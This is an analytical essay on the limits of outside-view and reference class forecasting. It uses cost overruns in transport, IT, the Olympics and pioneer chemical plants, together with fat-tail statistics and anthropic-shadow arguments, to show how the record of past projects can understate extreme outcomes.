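# When the outside view is too optimistic: forecasting unprecedented projects and transformative AI

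## What the outside view is and how it can be too optimistic

The outside view is a forecast of a project's outcome based on the outcomes of similar past projects. For example, someone estimating the cost of a new railway looks up how far earlier railways ran over budget and assumes the new one will overrun by about as much. The inside view is a forecast based on the project's own plan and details, such as its tasks, the price of each, and what might go wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the groundwork for the outside view in 1979, and Britain and Denmark later required a formal version of it for large public transport projects.

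Planners need the outside view because inside views tend to be too optimistic. People underestimate the cost, duration and risks of their plans and overestimate the benefits, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg reported that, after inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8%, and roads 20.4%. These overruns had not shrunk over seventy years of records. Some of the error is honest self-deception, and some comes from promoters who skew their figures to win funding. Forecasting directly from the outcomes of past projects can avoid both problems.

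A forecast based on past cases can also be too optimistic. Using past cases removes the planner's own optimism, but those cases may not include outcomes as bad as the ones the new project could produce.

### The curriculum project

The standard illustration comes from 1976, when Kahneman was working with a team of academics and teachers on a new high-school curriculum in Israel. As Flyvbjerg retells it, each member wrote down how many months the work still needed, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to think of comparable teams at the same stage. He recalled that about 40% of them had given up and that the rest, as far as he could remember, had taken seven to ten years to finish. He thought the current team was slightly below average compared with those teams.

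The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. Even the most cautious estimate was five and a half years too short, an overrun of 220%. The expert already knew the relevant history when he wrote down his own estimate, but he didn't use it. The team didn't change its plan after hearing that history, either. In Kahneman's earlier account, quoted in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, the team "quietly dropped" the forecast from its discussions.

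The teams that the expert recalled form a reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. This one was rough because it came from one person's memory, and Kahneman's earlier account puts the chance of failure at one half instead of 40%. But it included the teams that gave up. If the expert had counted only finished curricula, seven to ten years would have looked like the full range of outcomes, and the forecast would have left out the most likely kind of disaster, giving up before the curriculum was finished.

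### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Reference class forecasting turns the expert's act of recall into a procedure with three steps.

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members really resemble the new project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the usual minimum at 20 to 30 projects.
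2. Work out the overrun of each, meaning the amount by which actual cost or time exceeded the estimate, as a share of the estimate. Sorted from smallest to largest, these overruns give a probability distribution.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its estimate to match.

The size of the adjustment depends on how much risk the funder will accept. A project has a 50% chance of staying within its P50 value and an 80% chance of staying within its P80 value. The uplift is the percentage a forecaster adds to the original estimate to reach the chosen value. For P80, it is the overrun that 80% of the past projects did not exceed. If B is the original estimate and u the uplift, the new budget is B × (1 + u).

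Flyvbjerg's figures for British transport planning, in constant prices, look like this:

| Type of project | Average overrun | P50 uplift | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

A motorway estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it (P50), and £132 million for an 80% chance (P80). Flyvbjerg recommends P50 only for funders who can absorb a high risk or who pay for many projects at once, so that savings on one cover overruns on another. A city building a single tramway with no extra money available should use P80 or higher. For bridges and tunnels, the average overrun is well above the P50 uplift, which indicates that a few very large overruns are raising the average.

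The outside view moves the planner's best guess towards the average of the class and widens the planner's range of outcomes towards the range of the class. The forecaster does not try to guess which particular things will go wrong. This is the method's great strength, because people are bad at imagining their own delays. It also makes the forecast depend entirely on the assumption that the new project and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that the new project counts as one more draw from the class and swapping it with an old one would not change the forecast.

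### The Edinburgh tram

Britain's transport department adopted these uplifts in the summer of 2004. The first recorded use came that October, when the engineering consultancy Ove Arup reviewed the business case of Edinburgh Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a council-owned company later called tie, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism, making a total of about £320 million.

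Arup applied the rail uplifts to the same base. The 40% uplift gave a P50 of £357 million, and the 57% uplift gave a P80 of £400 million. Half of past rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, so on that record the promoter's 25% gave it less than an even chance of staying within its figure. Arup thought even the higher numbers were probably too low, because the department had measured overruns from the decision to build, and Line 2 was still well short of that point, so its costs had more room to grow.

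In 2023 the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* put the best estimate of the tramway's cost at £835.7 million. The budget had been £545 million, for a line from the airport to Newhaven, on the coast. The line that opened in May 2014, almost three years late, ran only as far as York Place in the city centre. The inquiry expected the total cost to pass £1,043 million once the missing stretch was added.

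The outcome is nearly useless as a test of the 2004 forecast, though, because Arup had assessed a different line. The Scottish Parliament's *Edinburgh Tram (Line Two) Act 2006* authorised a route from St Andrew Square to the airport and on to Newbridge, which only partly overlaps with the finished tramway. The promoter had also abandoned the outside view by the time the council approved the line it built. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* records that the final business case of 2007 made no allowance for optimism. It relied on the team's own risk assessment, which came to between 12% and 15%. The team described this as a P90, a figure with only a 10% chance of being too low. The P90 uplift for past rail projects was 68%.

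The inquiry blamed the failure on people more than on forecasts. The promoter had planned to finish the design and move the underground pipes and cables before signing the main construction contract, but it signed with both jobs incomplete. It also managed its contractors badly. The Scottish government replied that some of the inquiry's conclusions went beyond the evidence, Railway Gazette reported. Mismanagement would do little to excuse an error in a reference class forecast, since the class includes badly run projects too. But a single overshoot cannot refute a P80, because one project in five will exceed the figure even if it is right.

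It is not even clear that the tram's overrun stayed within the 57% uplift. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% in real terms, but they used a final cost of £776 million, a figure from before the inquiry added items that the council had left out. That sum also paid for a shorter line than the one in the estimate.

More usefully, the inquiry noticed that a P80, like any confidence level, gives the chance that a project will exceed its budget but not by how much. Of the 63 light-rail projects that Flyvbjerg and Budzier collected, 6% had overruns of 143% or more. A council could therefore have a sound P80 forecast and still face a small chance of a bill more than twice the original estimate. When such extremes are common enough to dominate the average, the distribution has a fat tail, and the P80 gives little information about the losses that matter most.

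### How accurate the method has been

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest assessment of the method's record. It reviews 61 papers, and most of the direct comparisons favour the method. The method brought cost forecasts closer to final costs for 420 public buildings in Turkey, the Stuttgart 21 railway project in Germany and a long bridge over Hangzhou Bay in China.

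Reference class forecasting does not always improve on traditional estimates. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent reason to switch to it, apparently because the road administration's forecasts were already good. A researcher who followed a Danish megaproject over time concluded that the method had not improved its estimates, since politics and personal judgement shaped the corrected figures as much as the original ones. For nine American nuclear plants, traditional estimates of decommissioning costs could do better at moderate levels of confidence, while reference class forecasting tended to do better at high ones. The method can also be too pessimistic. Applied to 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank had financed, it would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, with no overall gain.

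The result in the review that matters most for projects without close precedents comes from Batselier and Vanhoucke, who tried four reference classes on a construction project, ranging from construction in general to the finishing of offices. They compared the forecasts with those from two conventional techniques, Monte Carlo simulation, which runs through many random combinations of a project's possible outcomes, and earned value management, which projects the final cost from progress so far. Reference class forecasting was more accurate only when the past projects were sufficiently similar to the one at hand. A single study of one project cannot establish how similar they must be, but the result is what one would expect of a method that depends on exchangeability.

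Some projects have no similar past cases. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so one team whose work Cantarelli and colleagues discuss proposes forecasting from other kinds of project that are similarly new and complex. That may be the best available option, but those projects have much less in common with a fusion plant than 420 Turkish public buildings have with one another. A good record of forecasting the buildings therefore lends little support to the forecast for the fusion plant.

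### Two ways for precedent to mislead

Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that the outside view "may fail to predict extreme outcomes", meaning those beyond all precedent, and that choosing a reference class becomes harder when the technology is new. He did not think these limits affected most projects. He argued that the method helps most with the typical large project, which is new to the people building it but uses technology that others know well. Edinburgh's planners, for example, had never built a modern tramway, but many other cities had.

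A forecast based on precedent can be too optimistic about such a project for two separate reasons. First, the project may belong to the same class as the past cases, but those cases may understate the risk of very bad outcomes because the worst ones have not happened yet or nobody recorded them. Second, the project may not belong to that class, in which case even a complete and accurate record of the class would give the wrong forecast.

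The Edinburgh planners did both, even with an ordinary tramway. Their final business case noted that none of seven earlier British and Irish light-rail projects had an overrun greater than 25%. But if the true chance of an overrun of 143% or more is 6%, as in the larger class of 63, seven projects in a row will all avoid one about 65% of the time (0.94 to the seventh power). Seven projects without such an overrun are therefore weak evidence that the risk is absent.

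Two years earlier the planners had made the other mistake. They took an outside view in form, but they classified the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category whose members in the government's data were three road schemes. That category called for an uplift of 44%. The available funding exceeded the base cost by 54%, which was enough to cover the 44% uplift but not the 57% for rail or the 66% for "non-standard" engineering, the category in which Flyvbjerg and Budzier say the tram belonged. The promoter's risk manager told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that the non-standard allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system".

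Fixing one of these mistakes tends to make the other worse. Forecasters need a large sample to see the tail, and they usually get it by including less similar projects. If they include only close matches, they are left with a handful of cases in which the rare disaster has probably not occurred. The experts on Edinburgh disagreed about this tradeoff. Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *The Inquiry Report* recommended that official guidance give light rail its own reference class, whereas Flyvbjerg and Budzier found light rail statistically similar to other rail and warned that a separate class would throw away useful data.

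"Too optimistic" means different things for different forecasts. A cost forecast is too optimistic if it sets the budget too low or gives too little weight to overruns that would ruin the funder. A safety forecast is too optimistic if it puts the chance of an accident or a catastrophe too low. A short record is especially misleading about safety, because a system that has not yet failed has no failures to count.

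Optimism about time is more confusing, because the direction of the error depends on who is using the forecast. An optimistic forecast is too early for people building a technology and too late for people who have to prepare for it. Many forecasters have to prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution. A reference class full of late and disappointing technologies is a useful corrective for a company promising such a system by a certain date, but it could lead a government to think it has more time to put safeguards in place than it does.

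## Why a record of past projects can hide the worst outcomes

Edinburgh's planners were reassured by seven earlier light-rail projects, none of which had run more than 25% over budget. But if the new tramway was exchangeable with those seven, each of the eight was equally likely to have the largest overrun, so Edinburgh had a one-in-eight chance of setting a new record. Under the same assumption, the next project has a larger overrun than all n past ones with probability 1/(n + 1), and at least one of the next k projects does with probability k/(n + k). A ministry that pays for seven more tramways therefore has an even chance that at least one will have a larger overrun than any of the first seven.

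These odds are the same for thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions, but the margin by which a new record exceeds the old one differs enormously between them.

### Fat tails and the size of the next record

The usual model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Let X be the outcome, for example a project's final cost divided by its estimated cost. For every value x above some starting point m,

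P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α)

The exponent α is the tail index. Doubling x halves the chance of exceeding it when α is 1, and cuts that chance to an eighth when α is 3. Low values are common among disasters. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents.

In a Pareto tail, the outcomes above any threshold follow the same formula, with the threshold in place of m, and their average is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. If the threshold is the old record, this average is the expected size of a new record. It is 1.5 times the old record if α is 3, three times if α is 1.5, and eleven times if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or below, the average is infinite, so in practice the average of a sample never stabilizes, because occasionally a new case is large enough to change it substantially. Most new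 records are much smaller than these averages. When α is 1.5, half of them are less than 1.6 times the old record, and a few enormous ones raise the average to three times.

In *Regression to the tail*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2021) found usable cost overrun figures for 19 Olympic Games held between 1960 and 2016. The worst was Montreal in 1976, which cost 8.2 times its estimate. If the next Games are exchangeable with those 19, they have a one in twenty chance of exceeding Montreal's overrun. If they do, their expected cost is about 12 times the estimate if α is 3 and about 25 times if α is 1.5. Either way, a host city that had budgeted for the worst case on record would be badly short.

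Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that a still larger Olympic overrun is only a matter of time. That is true, but it would also be true if overruns had a thin tail, because any series of exchangeable cases keeps producing new records. A fat tail makes the margin between successive records larger.

The same arithmetic can estimate the losses that a P80 uplift leaves out. With Britain's 2004 uplift for rail, a P80 budget is 1.57 times the estimate. If costs beyond that point follow a Pareto tail, the projects that exceed the budget will cost on average 2.4 times the original estimate at an α of 3, 4.7 times at 1.5 and 17 times at 1.1, although the uplift is 57% in all three cases. A P95 budget makes an overshoot less likely, but the funder still knows no more about how large the overshoot would be.

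### Overruns in IT projects

IT projects offer the best evidence on how common and how large extreme overruns are, because there are thousands of them. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 projects and found that they went over budget by 27% on average, but one in six went over by an average of 200%.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, which cost $56.5 billion in total. About half came from American federal agencies, through freedom of information requests. The rest came from firms. The researchers approached 367 firms and 29 agreed to take part, including some consultancies and software suppliers with records on many clients. The researchers could calculate a cost overrun for 4,677 projects. The median project cost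 exactly what was estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate. The most extreme case was a small workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

To measure the tail, they followed a procedure that the computer scientist Aaron Clauset and two colleagues had published in 2009.

1. Find the exponent that makes the observed overruns most probable.
2. Try every possible starting point for the tail and keep the one at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. Here it was twice the estimate.
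3. Redraw the sample at random 5,000 times to see how much the answers vary.
4. Test whether the data differ detectably from a power law, the family of curves to which the Pareto belongs.
5. Compare the fit with that of a rival curve. They chose the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the overrun follows a bell curve.

The paper reports an exponent of 2.3 for the height of the probability curve. The tail index in the formula above is one lower, at 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across the redrawn samples. The data passed the test in the fourth step. At an index of 1.3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and a new record would on average be 4.3 times the old one. The expected record grows by a factor of about six for every tenfold increase in the number of projects observed, so small studies will usually make IT projects look safer than they are. This may partly explain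 why the average overrun was 27% among the first 1,471 projects and 80% in the later sample, though the samples differ in other ways.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and say that the average IT overrun "does not exist". They base this on the upper part of the tail, where the tail index fell below 1 when they started the fit anywhere between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate. But the index rose above 1 again for higher starting points, and only the farthest part of a tail determines whether its mean is finite, so the paper's evidence for an infinite mean is weak.

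The paper also says that 26.5% of observations lie in the tail, but this is a percentage of only the 1,870 projects that went over budget, as Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explained in *Author's clarification*. The 495 projects in the tail make up 10.6% of all 4,677, so the 26.5% figure does not mean that a quarter of IT projects cost more than double their estimates.

The proposed explanation for this pattern in IT costs is that the components of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one spreads to others, as fire spreads between neighbouring trees. The researchers simulated a project with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half had no links to others, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25 and another had 75. In each run, one randomly chosen component overran by up to 280 units, and every component downstream of it overran by the same amount.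 Over 5,000 runs, the project overruns had a tail index of 1.5, close to that of the real data.

The simulation shows that dependence between components could produce a fat tail, but it is weak evidence that dependence produced the one seen in real IT projects. The researchers built the two heavily connected components into the model, citing earlier surveys of real systems. The simulated tail also began at about 29 times the budget, whereas the real one began at twice. Nobody has yet checked whether the IT projects with the worst overruns were the most interconnected.

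### Comparing 23 types of project

A newer dataset puts IT beside other kinds of project. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, list 11,011 projects of 23 types and measure each overrun in constant prices from the final decision to invest. A selection:

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
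| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

On both measures IT looks safer than nuclear power or the Olympics, but it looks riskier for extreme overruns. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026) fitted a Pareto curve to each project type and found that only IT had a tail index of 1 or less. According to a summary by Percival, who writes a newsletter about public-sector reform, IT's index was 0.92, and the IT projects that ran more than 50% over budget overran by 453% on average. If so, that 18% of projects accounts for the entire average overrun, and the other 82% must have come in about 12% under their estimates on average.

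A nuclear plant will therefore probably go far over budget, and its funders can plan for that. An IT project will probably avoid a large overrun, which makes it harder for funders to take the small risk of a ruinous one seriously beforehand.

The comparison also undermines the 2021 Olympics paper's conclusion that the Games, too, had an infinite average overrun. That result does not hold with 21 Games and a consistent method. The earlier paper's 19 cases were too few to support that conclusion, however alarming they were.

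*Modular Natives* makes a similar leap. It sorts projects into those assembled from standard repeated units (solar, wind, pipelines and power lines) and everything else, finds tail indices of 2.63 and 0.97 respectively, and concludes that projects in the second group carry infinite risk. But 5,360 of the 10,399 projects in that group are IT projects, and IT is the only type with an index below 1 when measured alone, so the pooled figure shows little about dams or railways.

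### Doubts about the power law

Lognormal and Pareto curves can be nearly indistinguishable over the range of the data and then diverge beyond it. The 2022 IT study fitted both to all projects above their estimates, before using a higher starting point for the tail. The Pareto fit gave an over-budget project a 0.6% chance of costing more than ten times its estimate, compared with about 1% for the lognormal. The chance of costing more than a hundred times the estimate was about one in 25,000 under the Pareto fit and roughly one in 100 million under the lognormal. A forecaster who had only seen costs of up to ten times the estimate would have almost no basis for choosing between the two curves.

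In this case, the most extreme projects fit the power law better than the lognormal. The largest overruns in the private and public sectors were about 280 and 240 times the estimate, and the preferred power law, with an index of 1.3, predicts about one project above 200 times in a sample of this size. The formal tests are also evidence against the lognormal, but weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The lognormal failed its goodness-of-fit tests with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. The power law fit better in a direct comparison, but that comparison covered every project above its estimate, while the paper's preferred power law starts only at twice the estimate.

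The sample is a bigger worry, because only 8% of the firms approached agreed to take part, and those that keep good records and share them are probably better managed than average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect results across all firms to be worse than those in their sample. On the other hand, a tiny budget can make a ratio enormous, as with the $1,500 workflow job. They checked for this and found similar tails among small, medium and large projects. Still, nearly all of the figures on IT and across project types come from one overlapping group of researchers and the database they built. In the *Modular Natives* paper, they ask others to replicate their findings with different data.

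One objection is that no real loss is infinite, because funders run out of money or cancel. Chen and Wang reply that models with infinite means often fit the data best, and that cutting them off at some limit can give varying or misleading results. Suppose the index is 0.92 and a funder always cancels once the cost reaches ten times the start of the tail. The average cost of projects in the tail is then 3.5 times the starting point. If the funder holds out until a hundred times, the average is 6.6, and at a thousand times it is 10.2. With an index of 3, the average is about 1.5 in all three cases. Cancellation therefore makes the expected loss finite, but for a very fat tail its size depends mainly on when the funder would actually stop, which forecasters cannot learn from a record of completed projects. Some funders cannot stop at all. Olympic hosts, for example, must guarantee to cover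 any overrun and cannot move the opening date.

### Uncertainty about the curve itself

The calculations so far have treated the tail index as known, but forecasters have to estimate it from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely than the best-fitting curve implies.

The effect appears even when the true distribution has thin tails. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and a forecaster has seen five of them, with sample mean x̄ and sample standard deviation s. Plugging those two numbers into a bell curve gives a chance of one in 740 that the next outcome will be more than 3s above x̄. But five cases can easily understate the real spread. If the forecaster starts with no opinion about the true mean and spread and averages over all the values that fit the data, the forecast for the next case is

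x̄ + s√(1 + 1/n) × t

where n is the number of past cases and t follows Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The chance of exceeding 3s is now one in 38. The t-distribution is itself a power law in its tails, with an index of n − 1. The forecaster's ignorance has produced a fat tail that the process does not have, and the tail gets thinner only as more cases come in.

If cost overruns are lognormal, their true mean is finite. But a forecaster who applies the same method to their logarithms and converts back will get an infinite expected overrun, however many past cases there are.

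We can do the same averaging roughly for IT. If the tail index is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.5, one standard deviation either side of 1.3, the average new record is seven times the old one, compared with 4.3 times for an index of exactly 1.3. The chance of an outcome a thousand times the start of the tail doubles. Both figures rise because an index of 1.1 increases them far more than an index of 1.5 reduces them.

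In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman applied this mathematics to climate policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. How much the planet will warm is uncertain, and there are few past data on extreme warming, so the forecast of future consumption has a t-like tail on the bad side. Economists also usually assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman showed that these assumptions together make the expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. He did not suggest spending infinite sums. Setting a limit on how bad things can get avoids the infinity, but nobody knows where to set it, and the choice largely determines the answer.

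William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must grow without bound as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that a society would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, which no society does. Societies can also learn and change course before the worst happens.

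Nordhaus is persuasive about the infinity, which comes as much from the assumption about value as from the scarcity of data. But his reply does not address the t-distribution, which raises the probability from one in 740 to one in 38 without any assumption about value. His point about changing course also applies only to harms that develop slowly enough for someone to notice and respond.

### What happened when Britain collected more cases

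If small samples tend to miss the worst outcomes, collecting more projects should raise the upper uplifts. The British Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) came close to testing this by repeating the 2004 exercise with almost six times as many projects.

| Type of project | Projects, 2004 | Projects, 2020 | P50 uplift, 2004 and 2020 | P80 uplift, 2004 and 2020 |
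|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15%, 16% | 32%, 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23%, 20% | 55%, 62% |
| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40%, 19% | 57%, 60% |

All three P80 figures rose, but the P50 figure barely changed for roads, fell slightly for bridges and tunnels, and fell by more than half for rail. The old figures would have over-corrected a rail project funded at P50 and under-corrected a road project funded at P80.

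This pattern fits the idea that the first samples missed some of the tail, but a change in the mix of countries explains part of it. In the 2004 sample, 128 of the 172 road projects were British. In the 2020 sample, only 202 of the 977 were, and the P80 for those alone was 37%, much closer to the original 32%. The larger sample therefore gives a better picture of how badly road projects can go worldwide, but not obviously of how badly they go in Britain.

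The 2020 figures also show what a P80 can conceal. IT has a higher average overrun (42%) than rail (30%) or bridges and tunnels (28%), but its P80 is the lowest of the three, at 50%. A funder comparing only P80s would conclude that IT needed the smallest reserve. Even the averages understate the gap, because the Department for Transport left out the top and bottom 5% of cases when calculating them. That is a sensible way to stop a few odd records from distorting a typical figure, but it also removes the projects that matter most in a fat tail. In the comparison of 23 project types, which includes almost the same number of IT projects, IT's average overrun is 73%.

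### Projects missing from the record

More data will not help if the database leaves out the worst projects. The 2022 IT study excluded all cancelled projects because organisations rarely keep final figures for them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that including these projects would have made the results worse.

Suppose a database holds only finished projects, and 80% of them stayed within some budget. If one in five projects is abandoned, only 64% of the projects that started were finished within that budget (0.8 × 0.8). At the 40% abandonment rate that the curriculum expert recalled in Israel, the figure is 48%. Someone deciding whether to begin a project would then have a less than even chance of finishing it within what looks like the P80 budget.

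It is less clear whether including the missing projects would also raise the average cost overrun, because a project stopped early may have spent very little. The buyer still ends up with nothing, so even an accurate cost forecast can leave out the main loss.

Unfinished projects cause a similar problem. The slowest projects enter a database last, so at any given moment the missing ones are disproportionately late. In a note on its research into rail overruns, the Department for Transport said that rail improvements were still under way. Forecasts for large or complicated schemes of that kind most needed comparators, but the comparable projects were still being built. The department told anyone appraising such a scheme to look for better evidence.

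For 11 of the 30 Olympic Games between 1960 and 2016, researchers could not find reliable figures for both the estimate and the final cost. Poor accounting and poor cost control probably go together, so the missing Games may have had larger overruns than the rest.

### Disasters that leave no observers

No record could include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to read it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes the past look safer than it was.

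Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of striking the Earth at some point in the past, and that if it struck, there was a 10% chance that human beings would still come to exist. Of 100 such planets, 50 would escape the catastrophe, five would suffer it and still produce people, and 45 would suffer it and never produce people. People would exist on 55 planets, and only five of those, or 9%, would have the catastrophe in their past. Anyone who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events. The paper is concerned with events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces in the ground.

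In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) argues against the claim that this creates a bias like survivorship bias in estimates of catastrophic risk. If the chance of catastrophe was 50% on 100 planets, as before, and 10% on another 100, people would find a clean record on 50 planets in the first group and 90 in the second. A clean record therefore favours the lower risk by 90 to 50. Someone would calculate the same odds if the catastrophe never killed anybody, since a planet with a clean record is one where it did not strike. When a record does show a catastrophe, its deadliness also has no effect on the odds, because it leaves nobody alive on the same fraction of stricken planets in both groups.

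The disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. People exist on 91 of the low-risk planets and only 55 of the high-risk ones, so their existence is evidence of low risk, which offsets the shadow. But someone who has already used human existence to judge how likely each level of risk is cannot use it again. That person can use only the condition of the record. It is clean on 91% of the inhabited high-risk planets and 99% of the inhabited low-risk ones, so a clean record is weak evidence of low risk. Most estimates of natural risks start from physics or geology and don't take human survival into account, so the case against the shadow looks stronger for them.

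This argument does not offset the bias in project databases. A researcher would be there to study finished IT projects whether firms abandoned 5% of their projects or 50%, so the researcher's existence is no evidence about the rate of abandonment. The argument also does not make a short record without disasters reassuring. If a disaster had a 3.7% chance of happening each year, there would still be a one in twenty chance of getting through eighty years without one.

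## How much new technology adds to cost and lowers performance

A forecast based on a complete record of past projects can still be too optimistic if the new project uses technology that none of them used. A plant or system is first-of-a-kind when nobody has proved its technology at that scale or in that use. The novelty penalty is the measured extra cost, delay or failure that goes with unproven technology. The most detailed measurements of this penalty come from chemical plants.

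During the 1970s, estimates of the cost of making liquid fuel from coal and shale kept rising much faster than inflation. The US government was preparing to subsidise plants to make this fuel, but too few existed to form a reference class. The Department of Energy therefore paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to study the most similar plants that existed in useful numbers. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected data from 34 companies on 44 plants in the United States and Canada, most of which processed chemicals, oil or minerals. Most used some technology that was new to commercial production, and a few standard plants served as a baseline.

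### How far early estimates fell short

The cost analysis covers 106 estimates for 40 of the plants. Merrow and colleagues wanted to know how badly engineers had misjudged the plants themselves, so they removed the effects of anything an estimator could not have foreseen. They converted costs to 1980 dollars, replaced each estimator's inflation forecast with actual inflation, and adjusted for owners' later decisions to change a plant's capacity or products. They subtracted the cost of strikes, bad weather, shortages and regulations introduced after the estimate. They also dropped estimates that managers had ordered their staff to reduce. These reduced estimates usually fell even further below the actual cost than the ones they replaced.

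These outside events explained only about a quarter of the average underestimate. The rest remained after the corrections:

| Stage of the estimate | Number | Accuracy planners expected | Average estimate as share of actual cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 (research and development) | 7 | ±40% | 49% | 23 points |
| Class 1 | 18 | ±30% | 62% | 23 points |
| Class 2 (end of project definition) | 30 | ±20% | 78% | 15 points |
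| Class 3 (engineering at least 30% complete) | 27 | ±10% | 83% | 12 points |
| Class 4 (engineering nearly complete) | 24 | ±5% | 93% | 8 points |

The plants almost always cost more than estimated, although planners had expected their errors to fall evenly on both sides of the actual cost. In the worst case, a plant cost more than five times its estimate. The largest overestimate was only about 10% above the actual cost.

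### The cost equation

To explain why some estimates were so much worse than others, Merrow and colleagues used regression, which finds the weights that best predict an outcome from several measurements at once. They arrived at this equation:

estimated cost / actual cost = 1.12196 − 0.00297 × PCTNEW − 0.02125 × IMPURITIES − 0.01137 × COMPLEXITY + 0.00111 × INCLUSIVENESS − 0.04011 × PROJECT DEFINITION

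A result of 1 means the estimate was right, and a result of 0.5 means the plant cost twice its estimate. If the process is still in research and development, the weight on project definition is 0.06361 instead of 0.04011.

| Variable | What it measures | Scale | Sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCTNEW | Percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology unproven in commercial use | 0 to 100 | 28.7 |
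| IMPURITIES | Engineers' rating of the trouble that impurities caused during development | 0 (none) to 5 (major) | 2.3 |
| COMPLEXITY | Number of continuously linked process steps | 1 upwards | 5.7 |
| INCLUSIVENESS | Percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate covers | 0 to 100 | 35.8 |
| PROJECT DEFINITION | How little the team knows about the site and the engineering | 2 (fully defined) to 8 (undefined) | 3.8 |

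Impurities build up as a plant recycles its materials, and they can corrode equipment or ruin catalysts. A rating of corrosion problems would have predicted costs nearly as well, so the impurities variable probably stands for a wider group of design problems that engineers discover late. The three items behind inclusiveness are land, initial stocks (including spare parts and catalysts), and the wages of staff hired before opening. They are probably more a sign of a careful estimate than a major expense.

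The definition score has two parts, each from 1 to 4. The first averages four ratings of how much the team knows about the plant's layout, the site's soil and water, environmental requirements, and health and safety requirements. The second rates how far the engineering has progressed. Poor definition does more damage while a process is still in research and development, perhaps because knowing the site helps little until engineers understand what they will build there.

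Suppose three plants each have six process steps and an estimate that covers one of the three items (an inclusiveness of 33).

| | Proven plant | Mostly new plant | Mostly new plant still in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCTNEW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| IMPURITIES | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| PROJECT DEFINITION | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Process still in research and development | No | No | Yes |
| Estimated cost / actual cost | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
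| Actual cost as a multiple of the estimate | 1.08 | 1.44 | 2.6 |

A simple outside view would budget all three plants at 1.28 times their estimates, because the average ratio of estimated to actual cost across the 106 estimates was 0.78. That is too much for the proven plant and about half of what the plant still in development needs. The equation is more accurate than the average because it uses the features that set a plant apart from others in its class.

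New technology also adds more to the cost of a project that has other problems. Raising PCTNEW from 0 to 80 always lowers the ratio by 0.24, but the cost is the estimate divided by the ratio, so the same drop adds more to the cost when the ratio is already low. The new technology adds 37% of the original estimate to the cost of the well-defined plant, and 99% of the original estimate to the cost of the plant still in development.

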